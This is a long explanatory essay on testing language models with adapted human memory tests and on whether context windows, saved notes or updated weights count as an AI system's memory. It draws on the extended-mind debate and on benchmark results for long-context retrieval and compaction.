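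### How the tests work in people

*The Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test* (Loring, Saurman and colleagues, 2022) traces the test to a 15-word list by the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède. An examiner reads out 15 unrelated words, and the person repeats as many as she can in any order. They do this five times with the same list. The examiner then reads a different list of 15 words, list B, and the person recalls it. Immediately afterwards, she recalls the first list without hearing it again. She spends the next half hour on other tasks, such as copying a complicated figure and repeating digits, and then recalls the first list once more. Finally, she picks out its 15 words from a sheet that also contains 15 others.

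The California Verbal Learning Test follows the same plan with 16 words from four categories. *Discrimination within Recognition Memory in Schizophrenia* describes a version that uses fruits, clothing, tools, and herbs and spices. Neighbouring words on the list come from different categories, so the examiner can see whether the person regroups them by category. The person then tries again, with the category names as cues. In *Examining Delayed Recall in Cochlear Implant Users*, Brumer, Elkins and colleagues (2021) gave the test to 18 people. After list B, they recalled an average of 10.1 words without cues and 11.3 with them, so the cues helped them recall some words they couldn't recall unaided.

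*Release of cognitive and multimodal MRI data* (Clark and Maguire, 2023) describes two tests from the Wechsler Memory Scale that use other material. In story recall, the person hears two short stories and retells each one immediately and again after 30 minutes, earning a point for every correct piece of information, up to 50. In paired associates, the examiner reads out 14 pairs of words, then says the first word of each pair and asks for the second, correcting any mistakes. They go through the pairs four times, in a new order each time, and the person tries again 30 minutes later without corrections. In both tests, the person is not told in advance about the delayed recall.

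### Scoring one record

Suppose a woman of 52 takes the Rey test and produces this invented record:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First list, trials 1 to 5 | 6, 9, 11, 12 and 12 words |
| List B | 5 words |
| First list, right after list B | 10 words |
| First list, after 30 minutes | 9 words |
| Recognition | Accepts 14 of the 15 old words and 2 of the 15 new ones |
| Wrong words during recall | 2, one of them from list B |

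Her scores on the five trials form her learning curve. They add up to 50 words. If she had stayed at six words, the total would have been 30, so she gained 20 words from repetition.

Retention is delayed recall divided by the score on the last learning trial. The woman's was 9/12, or 75%, so she lost 25%. Alviarez-Schulze, Cattaneo and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and Normative Data of the Spanish Version*, tested 602 healthy adults aged 41 to 65, who averaged 6.3 words on the first trial, 12.7 on the fifth and 11.4 after 20 to 25 minutes. Their average loss was 11%, with individual results ranging from a loss of 62.5% to a gain of 25%. The woman's loss is larger than average, which may be partly because she also had to learn a list B and those adults didn't.

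Her two wrong words are intrusions, words that a person produces in recall although they weren't on the list. The healthy adults averaged 0.67.

She recognised 14 words but recalled only nine. Recognition is easier because she only has to judge whether a word is familiar, while recall requires her to produce it. Clinicians often take a large gap between the two scores as a sign that someone has stored the words but has trouble retrieving them. Loring and colleagues caution against this, because the gap averaged 2.7 words among healthy volunteers aged 50 to 54 and 4.7 among those in their early seventies. She also accepted two new words, which matters because anyone who says yes to everything will recognise all 15 old ones.

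### What each part of the test does to a model

The half hour of other tasks stops people from rehearsing the words, which clears them from working memory. List B tests for retroactive interference, in which learning it makes the first list harder to recall, and proactive interference, in which the first list makes list B harder to learn. Repetition shows how quickly someone learns.

Interference can also come from outside the test. In Loring and colleagues' study, 46.2% of volunteers wrongly recognised the word "face," which they had encountered earlier that day in a dementia screening test.

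These features affect a model differently:

| Feature | In a person | In a model with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour passes | Memories fade | Nothing changes in the weights or the context window |
| Other tasks fill the gap | Rehearsal stops | More text enters the window, which may make the list harder to use |
| List B | Competes with the first list | Competes with it while both are in the window |
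| Five repetitions | Recall improves | A capable model can copy the list after one reading |
| A new session | Makes little difference | The list disappears |

Some human measures become meaningless as a result. A model that repeats all 15 words on all five trials has a total of 75. Subtracting five times its first score leaves a gain of zero, the same as for someone who never recalled a word.

Retention is also hard to interpret. If a model with fixed weights learns the list in one session and takes the delayed test in another, its retention is 0/15, or 0%, which looks like total forgetting. If instead every trial takes place in a new session and the examiner asks for the words before showing them again, the model also scores zero on the last learning trial, and its retention is 0/0, which is undefined. The second result is more informative because the model never stored the list, so it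 could not have forgotten it.

For a language model, the equivalent of the delay in a human memory test has to be intervening text, a new session or, if the model keeps training, further changes to its weights. Most published studies have used only intervening text.

### Word lists that stay in the context window

Early experiments used small models. *Memory GAPS* (2024) gave a 48-word list to Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and compared immediate with delayed tests. In the immediate test, the list came with every question. In the delayed test, it came once, at the start of a chat that also contained all the questions, so the list was still in the model's input when it answered.

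More recent models have little trouble with such lists. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a list of 120 words and later asked whether particular words had been on it. In one condition, the model first solved arithmetic problems, as people often do in such experiments. It recognized 100% of the old words both with and without the arithmetic, and mistook about 5% of the unrelated new words for old ones. The researchers label these conditions immediate and later recall, but both were recognition tests. In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), two open models also scored 100% when they chose which of two words had appeared in a list of 48.

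Harder material did produce errors. Cao and colleagues gave 980 invented pairs of objects and places to GPT-4.1, then tested it on those pairs and on 980 new combinations of the same objects and places. When each object and place appeared in only one pair, the model accepted 97.0% of the old pairs and 16.9% of the new ones. When each appeared in 20 pairs, it accepted 98.8% of the old pairs and 52.5% of the new ones. People also find facts harder to retrieve when the things in them have many other associations, which psychologists call the fan effect.

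This problem got worse as the test went on. Between the first 280 questions and the last batch, the model's acceptance of false pairs rose from 12.7% to 64.9%, while its acceptance of old pairs rose only from 95.5% to 99.0%. Anyone who counted only the old pairs would have concluded that its memory was improving.

### Does position on the list matter?

People recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, a pattern called the serial-position effect. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) tested for it in Pythia, a family of open models, using lists of facts. All the models did better on the first facts, and some also did better on the last. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported a similar pattern for much longer inputs.

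Language models and people can show similar recall curves for different reasons. A later paper also called *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes training several kinds of network on free recall, in which the order of the answers doesn't matter. A network that read its input from left to right favoured the beginning of the list, but T5, which reads its input in both directions, did not. The advantage for early items may therefore come largely from the direction of processing, whereas in people psychologists usually attribute it at least partly to extra rehearsal.

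Cao and colleagues found no serial-position effect in GPT-4.1, which recognised every word in its 12-word lists. This is weak evidence that newer models lack the effect, because a perfect score can't vary by position, and because even in people the effect is weaker in recognition than in recall.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a better idea of how models retrieve items from a list. The experimenters presented a sequence to four open models with seven to nine billion weights, repeated one item from it and measured which item each model predicted next. They averaged over 5,000 random orderings so that the meanings of the words wouldn't matter. The models strongly predicted the item that had originally followed the repeated one. Items from most other positions stayed at a common baseline, though those near the end of the sequence had some advantage. In people, recalling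 one word tends to bring back its neighbours, including the one before it. The models behaved more like a program that finds the current word earlier in the text and copies whatever followed it.

### Interference between old and new information

Copying works less well when the same cue has had many answers. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, adapted paired associates to test this in 39 models. They took 46 categories and repeatedly assigned each a new value. "Visual art," for example, might be impressionism at first and baroque later, with updates to the other categories in between. At the end, the model had to give either the first value or the latest one for every category. Both versions used the same text and differed only in the question.

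With three values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300 values, they got 24.6% of the first values right but only about 3% of the latest ones. All 39 models scored higher overall on first values than on latest ones. People in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with the older information. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that the human result depends on the procedure, and they didn't test people on the lists they gave the models.

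When the models missed the latest value, 56% of their errors were other values from the right category, which resemble human intrusions from an earlier list. Only 0.2% were values that had never appeared. Larger models recalled first values better, but size made no clear difference for latest values. Longer context windows didn't help with first values.

The figures for individual models should be read with caution. The researchers summarise each model's accuracy at all levels in one score, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o1, share a score near the maximum for first values. That is hard to reconcile with their results at 300 values per category, where GPT-5 got 38% right and o1 got 100%. But the overall pattern rests on many more results. An earlier paper, *Unable to Forget* (2025), also found that older values interfered with newer ones, and that telling a model to forget the older ones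 barely helped.

This matters for anyone who corrects an assistant several times in one long session. But it involves choosing among information still in the model's context, so it is at most evidence about working memory.

### Intelligence scales and dementia screening

Some researchers have given models whole test batteries. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), by Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, used the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which is separate from the Wechsler Memory Scale. The researchers turned its verbal comprehension and working memory tasks into written prompts and gave its visual tasks only to models that accept images. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such work, reports that models reached top human levels in verbal comprehension. None of the intelligence scale's tasks requires recall after half an hour, so even a perfect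 score would not test long-term storage.

The same review mentions that models show deficits on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point screening test for dementia. The test asks people to recall five words after about five minutes, but it also covers naming, attention, language and visuospatial skills, so a low total needn't reflect poor memory. If a chatbot takes the test in one chat, the five words are still in its context window, so failing to repeat them would suggest a problem with reading or following instructions. The five-word item may be a crude measure of memory even in people. Among Brumer and colleagues' 18 participants, scores on it were unrelated to scores on the much longer California test, though a study that small could easily miss a moderate relation.

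*RAIL* (2026) applies Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to models that process sound. In one task, a spoken lesson teaches invented words, such as "niok" for "sync data." In another, the model hears a collection of items and has to recall as many as it can. The tasks are named after associative memory and free-recall memory, two narrow abilities that the theory places under learning efficiency. But the recording is still in the model's input when it answers, so it can succeed without storing anything for later.

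### Do the scores mean the same thing?

A model tested within one session still has the list in its context when it answers. An equivalent test for a person would leave the list on the table while she answered, and would mostly measure whether she could read. Burnell and colleagues make the general point that we may learn little about an ability from a test that fails to isolate it.

Perfect scores also can't distinguish a good memory from a better one. Human studies can have the same problem. *A diet based on multiple functional concepts improves cognitive performance* used a Rey list doubled to 30 words because healthy volunteers might otherwise have scored too close to the maximum. A longer list is harder for a model too, but mainly because it makes text in the window harder to find and select.

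The published tests may also be in a model's training data. The Rey test is in the public domain, and Loring and colleagues print many of its words in their article, including "farmer," "turkey" and "moon." A model could produce some of these words in a new session because it was trained on text about the test, and an examiner might mistake this for delayed recall.

Published test material can also distort the errors that models make. Cao and colleagues used well-known lists of related words, such as "bed," "rest" and "tired," which lead many people to remember seeing "sleep" when it wasn't on the list. GPT-4.1 wrongly identified 11.4% of these missing words as having been on the lists, and the two smaller open models identified none. The models may be less prone to false memories than people are, but they may also have learned from psychology papers that "sleep" is the word left off the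 list.

For these reasons, human norms are a poor standard for judging models. Norms compare a person's score with those of people of similar age, and sometimes of the same sex and education, on the assumption that everyone forgets. There is no clear age to assign a model. Raw scores can still be compared with people's under the matched conditions that Burnell and colleagues propose.

### A protocol for models

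An examiner could adapt the human tests in the following way. The numbers are suggestions.

1. **Write new material.** Invent 40 pairs of made-up words and meanings, along with a short story, and keep them private. Prepare several equivalent sets, because a system may learn from the test itself.
2. **Measure guessing.** Ask for the answers in a new session before presenting anything.
3. **Repeat across sessions.** Present the set in five separate sessions. Start each one with a test, before showing the material again. The scores form a learning curve that text in the context window can't inflate.
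4. **Add interference.** With a separate set, give half of the made-up words a second meaning in a later session, then ask for both the old and the new meanings.
5. **Insert filler.** Give the system 0, 50,000 or 640,000 tokens of unrelated text. The last figure is roughly what an adult could read in two days. Also include a condition in which two days pass without any input.
6. **Test in a new session.** Ask for free recall first, then give the made-up words as cues, then test recognition. Use new combinations of old words and meanings as the false items, since GPT-4.1 had most trouble with these.
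7. **Repeat everything with new sets.** In Chattaraj and Raj's harder tests, accuracy on latest values jumped between more than 85% and less than 5% from one session to the next. An average would have described neither outcome, so the examiner should report the spread.

Unlike a human volunteer, the system being tested can be copied. After the fifth presentation, the examiner can make copies that include its notes and any changed weights, and give each copy a different amount of filler. The copy with no filler provides the score for the end of learning. Each recognition question can also go to a separate copy, so that earlier questions don't affect later ones.

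Suppose a system correctly guesses 4 of the 40 meanings beforehand, gets 34 right at the end of learning and gets 22 right after the longest filler. Plain retention would be 22/34, or 65%. Subtracting the four correct guesses from both scores gives 18/30, or 60%. If the score at the end of learning is no better than guessing, the examiner should report that the system learned nothing and leave retention blank.

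Brumer and colleagues used a scoring method that tracks each word separately. It counts the words a person recalled in no more than two of the five learning trials, the words recalled during learning but never after a delay, and the words recalled on some delayed tests but not others. These counts indicate problems with encoding, consolidation and retrieval, respectively. An updating model could have the same total score as a model with unreliable notes but a quite different pattern of failures.

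The examiner also has to decide whether to announce the later test. Alviarez-Schulze and colleagues telephoned 251 of their volunteers after a week and concluded that expecting the test had helped people remember, even though they were told not to practise. The effect could be much larger for a system that keeps notes, since a warning might prompt it to save the whole list word for word. Running the test with and without a warning would show how well the system chooses what to save when nobody tells it what will matter.

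Finally, the examiner should run the protocol separately for each memory configuration and publish the results side by side:

| Configuration | What can carry the material to the test |
|---|---|
| Same session | The context window |
| New session, no notes, fixed weights | Nothing, so any score above guessing suggests a leak |
| New session, notes on, fixed weights | Saved notes |
| New session, notes off, updated weights | The changed weights |
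| New session, product in its normal state | Whatever the product uses |

For the first row, the examiner presents the material, then the filler, then the questions, all in one session. Volunteers should take the test without notes so that their scores can be compared with those in the updated-weights row.

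## Which parts of an AI system count as its memory

Testing a system under several memory configurations produces several scores, and the examiner still has to decide which one describes the AI's memory. People disagree partly because "the AI" can mean at least four things. It can be a model with fixed weights that starts each session with an empty context window, the same model with an earlier conversation carried forward in that window, the product people use together with its saved notes, or a system that changes its weights as it works.

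The cipher test that Hendrycks and colleagues include under storage shows the difference. Suppose that on Monday an examiner teaches a cipher called Harbour, which reverses a word and then replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet. BREAD becomes DAERB and then EBFSC. All four systems can do this on Monday because the instructions are still in the context window. A week later the examiner asks for TIGER in Harbour, and the right answer is SFHJU.

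| System | Where the rule is during the week | What has to go right | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, new session | Nowhere | Nothing can | A lucky guess or a leak |
| Fixed weights, Monday's conversation carried forward | In the saved conversation | The conversation still fits in the window, and the model finds the rule in it | The model can follow instructions that are in its input |
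| Product with notes | In an external store | The product saved the rule accurately and retrieves it when the name comes up | The product kept the rule, though the model alone did not |
| Weights updated in use | In the changed weights | Training taught the model to apply the rule, and later training didn't damage it | The model itself learned, possibly at the expense of something else |

The carried-forward conversation and the note are more alike than the table suggests, because in both cases software outside the model keeps the text and puts it back in the context window. The main difference is that a note is shorter and something had to select what it contains. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the two consistently, counting neither as storage.

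### The case against workarounds

Hendrycks and colleagues call such arrangements "capability contortions," in which a system uses its strengths to make up for a serious weakness. They worry that these create "a brittle illusion of general capability" and that people will misjudge how soon AGI will arrive.

*A Definition of AGI* describes two ways developers compensate for a model's lack of long-term memory. The first is a long context window, which programmers use to give a model an entire codebase. The paper objects that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails for tasks that build up context over days or weeks. The second is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches an external store and adds what it finds to the model's input. The paper argues that RAG hides the model's inability to reliably recall what is already in its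 weights and its lack of a lasting memory of its own experiences that it can update. It accepts that RAG can search private documents, but considers looking up facts in a database no substitute for a "holistic, integrated memory."

The objection that a long context takes a lot of computation doesn't show that it isn't memory, and the amount of computation may fall. The objection about integration is more fundamental, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't define integration or report an experiment that tests for it.

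Yet the LoRA adapter, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as an example of what a real memory might look like, is also an addition to the model. A developer could keep an adapter file for each user, load it when the user logs in and unload it when the user leaves, without changing the original weights. A notes file could work the same way. So being part of the original model can't be their test for what counts as memory.

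An adapter takes part in computing every answer, while a note affects an answer only if the application puts it in the context window. The adapter therefore has an advantage, because the application doesn't have to predict which memories will be relevant. But the model may still be unable to use what it has stored, as results from the Qwen3 models trained on bare facts showed.

### The case for testing whole systems

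The products people use may be able to do things that their models can't do alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Adding explicit steps for reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play.

Burnell and colleagues argue that testing a model without the rest of its system will become less and less informative, because the results won't show how the product performs in use. They also point out that the human brain has modules too. But they acknowledge that testing the whole system has a drawback, because a model's apparent intelligence would then depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

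The scoring framework measures what a system accomplishes, not how, so notes that come with the product should count as memory. But it also lists tool use as a separate ability, so a product that handles its notes well might get credit for the same skill twice.

Their worry about internet search applies less to notes. A system that looks up a historical event online uses what other people learned and wrote down. A product's note about Harbour contains a rule that the product itself saved after encountering the cipher on Monday. The calculator comparison would be fair if the examiner had written the note and given it to the product.

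### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued about a similar case for decades. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries, so he looks up the address and then goes. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because his notebook serves the same function as her memory.

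"The Extended Mind" argues that if we would count a process as part of thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. One of its examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit, which they could also do in their heads.

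*Memento's Revenge* defends the claim that Otto believes the museum is at a certain address even before he checks his notebook. The objection is that he believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns where the museum is when he looks. Clark replies that we could describe Inga the same way, as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. We don't, because she simply uses her memory, and Otto uses his notebook just as automatically. The essay is named after *Memento*, a film others have used to illustrate what language models lack. Clark draws nearly the opposite lesson from the film, that under the right conditions Leonard's notes and tattoos could add to what he knows.

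Clark and Chalmers also think that something we can leave behind can be part of the mind, as long as it is reliably there when we need it. They argue that if people could plug an extra memory module into their brains, the module would be part of their thinking for as long as it was plugged in. A LoRA adapter is fairly similar to such a module.

### Does a notes file meet the conditions?

Not every notebook would qualify. Clark and Chalmers identify four features of Otto's case that make it convincing.

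The first condition is that Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant. A product that loads all its notes at the start of every session meets this condition, but one that lets the model decide when to search may not. Suppose a firm uses its own version of the Caesar cipher, which shifts letters by five places instead of the usual three. A model that learned the standard version in training might shift by three without checking the notes. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only if the model consults the files rather than ignoring them because it "already knows" the answer.

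Otto can also get at the information easily. A model can easily use notes already in its context window, but its access to notes in a database depends on the search. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) makes speed the main consideration for working memory. A store inside the agent's own program responds in about 100 microseconds and a networked one in about 110 milliseconds, roughly 1,100 times as long, so by that standard only the faster one could count as part of the agent's memory. For a cipher learned a week ago, a tenth of a second hardly matters. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman whose brain has a poor connection to her memories, and conclude that she still has the beliefs stored there if she can reach them. A search that misses the right note is therefore a bigger problem than a slow search.

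The third feature is trust. Otto automatically accepts what the notebook says, about as readily as other people accept their own memories. Clark thinks that mobile access to Google fails this condition. A notes file meets it if the model treats its record of the Harbour rule as settled, even if the model doesn't apply every note everywhere. Clark and Chalmers leave open what Otto would believe if somebody had tampered with his notebook. Designers of AI products have to answer this question, because a product may save text from web pages or shared documents, and a model that automatically trusted such notes would be easy to manipulate.

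Finally, Otto wrote down each piece of information because he had consciously accepted it. Nobody knows whether a model can consciously accept anything. Clark and Chalmers doubt that this condition is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs unconsciously. An examiner could instead check whether the system chose to save a note from its own experience or whether a user or developer wrote it.

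A file that the product writes for itself and loads into every session therefore meets the first two conditions about as well as Otto's notebook does. It should meet the trust condition less well if its designers are careful. The case for counting a database as memory is much weaker if the model searches it only occasionally.

### Adams and Aizawa's objection

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the whole argument rests on a mistake, because close interaction with a mind doesn't make something part of that mind. They mock the argument by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and suggest Clark would have to answer that it was coupled to the mathematician. Similarly, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely coupled to the muscle, but they aren't part of it.

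Adams and Aizawa think the kind of process matters, and that cognition requires representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook have their meaning because English speakers share a convention, but nobody agreed on what a pattern of activity in Inga's brain should stand for. Their earlier paper, *The bounds of cognition* (2001), argues only that nobody has shown that minds extend beyond the brain, not that they never could.

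In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark answers that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, yet it is part of a system that does. He asks whether the notebook belongs to a larger cognitive system, not whether it is cognitive by itself. To answer the point about meaning, he imagines Martians whose brains store images of printed pages and read them later. He argues that we would surely call this memory, even though the stored text gets its meaning from convention.

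Clark's neuron example answers the pencil joke, I think, but not the muscle example. It shows that a part of a thinking system needn't think on its own, but not which connections make something a part. To settle that, Clark has to rely on the conditions taken from Otto's case, which Adams and Aizawa don't accept as sufficient.

Adams and Aizawa's requirement about meaning would favour weights over notes as an AI system's memory. Notes are usually ordinary sentences, which get their meaning from convention, whereas no convention determines what the numbers in an adapter stand for. But if a model's internal states have no meaning of their own, neither the notes nor the weights would qualify. Adams and Aizawa also point to regularities in human memory, such as better recall of the beginning and end of a list. It would be odd to deny that a machine has memory because it remembers the middle equally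 well.

### Criteria an examiner can use

An examiner can rate a system's memory without deciding whether the system has a mind. The criteria below draw on both sides of the debate, and each comes with a test based on Harbour.

| Criterion | Test | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Encrypt TIGER in a new session a week later | Function |
| Unprompted use | The user says on Monday that messages to Ana must be in Harbour. A week later she asks for a message to Ana without mentioning the cipher | Function |
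| Integration with other knowledge | Advise the user on keeping her letters to Ana confidential, and notice that Harbour is easy to break | Function |
| Transfer to new tasks | Decrypt MJBOT (the answer is SNAIL) without having practised decryption, then learn a related cipher from fewer examples than a copy that never saw Harbour | Function |
| Bounded cost | Measure the time and price of an answer after a month of other material, and again after a year | Mechanism |

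When Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system remembers a user's preferences, they already require it to use them without being prompted. Their cipher test is easier in this respect because the examiner gives the cipher's name, which a program can use to search the notes. The request for advice about confidentiality is harder. A person who had learned the cipher might well think of it, but a search for notes on confidentiality may miss one that only describes how to reverse and shift letters.

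Integration can also refer to the mechanism of storing new information in the same weights as everything else. The test in the table deliberately does not require this, so a product passes if it finds the right note and combines it with what the model knows about codebreaking.

A limit on the resources a system can use to remember is a requirement on its mechanism, although an examiner can measure those resources without knowing how the system works. The complaint about long contexts falls under this requirement. Someone who read all day, every day, would take in about 117 million tokens in a year, and a system that had to reread all of them before every answer would fail. A notes file with a size limit or an adapter with a fixed number of weights would pass, but each would eventually have to discard or overwrite something.

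None of the five criteria requires new information to be in the weights. Adding that requirement would make part of the test about how the system is designed. The design still matters when the examiner chooses what to test, because a system that relies on notes is likely to fail when a question contains few words or details that the search can match, while a system that updates its weights is likely to fail on older material that later training has damaged.

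### Should people get notebooks too?

Psychologists don't let people take notes during a memory test, but disabling an AI product's notes takes away more. People without notes can still use their long-term memory, while a product with fixed weights has no other way to keep information from earlier sessions.

This is reasonable for diagnosis. A neurologist would test Otto without his notebook, and his low score would correctly show that his own memory was failing. But the score would not reliably predict whether he could find the museum with the notebook.

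Giving both sides notebooks would make the cipher test too easy, as it would the word-list test. A better comparison would be a month of ordinary office work, with hundreds of small corrections and no warning of when each will matter. The employee should keep her notebook, because no employer would ask her to work without it, but she would still rely on her own memory to realise that she had once written down something relevant. An AI product would have to do this by loading the right notes, searching for them at the right moment or changing its weights.

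## The context window as memory

A model could easily remember a month of office work if the whole record fit in its context window. Nobody would have to choose which notes to save or update the model's weights. Whether this would work depends on the resources a long window requires, how well models use what is in it, and what happens when it fills up.

### How a model uses earlier text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. In every layer, a list of numbers represents each token. To update the list for the latest token, a layer does the following:

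1. It multiplies the token's numbers by some of the model's weights to get three shorter lists, called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query represents what the token needs from other tokens, the key is what they can find it by, and the value is the information it passes on.
2. It compares the token's query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It then divides by the square root of the lists' length, which keeps the scores in a manageable range.
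3. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that every token gets a share and the shares add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its share, adds them all up, and uses the result to update the latest token's numbers.

This weighting is called attention. Suppose the text is "Our year starts in April. The first quarter starts in" and the last word scores 3 against "April," 1 against "year" and 0 against "Our." If we ignore the other words, "April" gets 84% of the attention, "year" 11% and "Our" 4%. The next word will probably be "April."

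The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when new text arrives, so the program running the model computes them once and keeps them in a store called the key-value cache. Each layer has several sets of keys and values, called key-value heads, and the size of the cache is:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for every token. A million tokens need about 330 GB.

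Adding a token to the cache doesn't overwrite anything, so it causes no catastrophic forgetting. But the cache grows with every token, and the model has to read all of it to produce each new one.

### How much of a job fits

Suppose an office worker reads for three hours a day at 250 words a minute, spends two hours in conversation at 150 words a minute and writes 3,000 words. That makes 66,000 words a day and 330,000 in a five-day week, or about 440,000 tokens.

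GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. That window could hold a little over two weeks of this work. Six months would take about 11.4 million tokens, and the cache in the example would grow to 3.7 terabytes. The estimate leaves out everything the worker sees that isn't text, as well as the model's own reasoning, which also takes up space in the window.

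### What models can learn from context

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled an early case of in-context learning. He gave a model a list of house prices and floor areas, and it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to the numbers, though not very well.

Learning from context can be more flexible than learning the same material through training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of invented facts, either in its context or through fine-tuning. In one test, the facts named a fictional celebrity and then described her, for example as the director of a certain film. The model had to pick the right name from the description.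 It was almost always right when the facts were in context, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong because it preferred names it had seen as answers in training.

The advantage was smaller for reversing comparisons between nonsense words, such as inferring from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Context also did better on syllogisms and, in preliminary experiments, on an invented mathematical procedure.

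The most realistic test used facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other facts in the set pointed to the same answer. Putting the facts in context still worked better overall, but it helped very little when the model had read only which larger category something belonged to and had to infer the rest. By contrast, a person who learns that a grud is a kind of mammal can infer a good deal about gruds from what she knows about mammals.

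Lampinen and colleagues had to cut their largest datasets to an eighth of their size before putting them in context, because the model did worse with more text. They also improved fine-tuning by having the model draw inferences from the facts in context and adding these to the training material. In many cases, the fine-tuned model then did better than the model given the facts in context.

*CL-bench* (2026) covers more of what a new employee has to learn than reversals and syllogisms do. It includes fictional legal systems, new programming languages, product manuals and data in which the model has to discover a pattern. Discovering the pattern is probably the closest to learning on the job, where the rules are often unwritten.

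### How performance falls with length

Long inputs may be harder partly because the shares of attention given to all tokens must add up to 1, so every extra token takes some attention from the relevant one. If all the irrelevant tokens score 0, the relevant token needs a score of 6.9 to get half the attention among a thousand others, and 13.8 among a million. Training can produce such scores, but this is harder when the text contains many passages that closely resemble the right one.

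OpenAI's MRCR benchmark tests this. The model reads a long artificial conversation containing several similar pieces of writing and has to reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs (LLM Stats, *OpenAI-MRCR*). The figures below are for the version with eight similar items. Those for the two older models come from the blog CodingFleet, which credits them to OpenAI, and the rest come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

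| Input length in tokens | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000–8,000 | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 64,000–128,000 | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – |
| 128,000–256,000 | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 256,000–512,000 | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000–1 million | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

CodingFleet also gives scores for two competitors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 59.2% in the 128,000–256,000 range to 32.2% in the longest range, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.9% to 26.3%.

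A large advertised window was therefore a poor guide to how much text a model could use reliably. Astra has nearly closed the gap on this test, according to OpenAI's own measurements. This is good evidence that the decline is avoidable at these lengths.

However, the test only requires the model to find a passage and copy it. If a manager asks when a supplier promised to deliver, the answer may be in a single email. But to tell her whether the supplier has become less reliable since the payment terms changed, the model has to find the date of the change and every delivery before and after it, then compare them. If the answer depends on ten facts, a model that finds each one 96% of the time, independently of the others, will find all ten only 66% of the time. At 74% per fact, it will find all ten only 5% of the time.

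Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a vendor's page of independent test results, lists a score of 81% for the model on long-context reasoning. That is well below its MRCR scores, but the tests use different questions, so the gap is only a rough sign that combining facts is harder than finding them.

### Compaction

When a long task fills the context window, the system has to remove some text. The simplest method is to drop the oldest text. With compaction, the system instead writes a summary of the work so far and continues from that, which frees most of the space.

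A summary necessarily leaves things out. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. Over a long task, the system has to summarise its own summaries, and the record of one failed repair might change like this (the example is invented):

| Stage | What the context contains |
|---|---|
| Original | Retrying the request failed because the server closes idle connections after 30 seconds |
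| First summary | Retrying failed because of a connection timeout |
| Second summary | Retrying did not work |
| Third summary | Tried several fixes for the connection problem |

After the second summary, the model can still avoid repeating the failed repair, but the summary no longer includes the reason it failed, so the model may try something else that fails for the same reason. After the third, it may try the same repair again. If each compaction had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten compactions. The actual rate surely depends on the detail, and OpenAI gives no figure for it.

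The system has to select what to keep before it is clear what will be needed. OpenAI's programming product, Codex, now offers an experimental alternative in which Astra keeps notes from one window to the next and can search the earlier windows. This makes omissions less serious, because a detail missing from the notes may still be in the old text.

### Learning a game with and without its own reasoning

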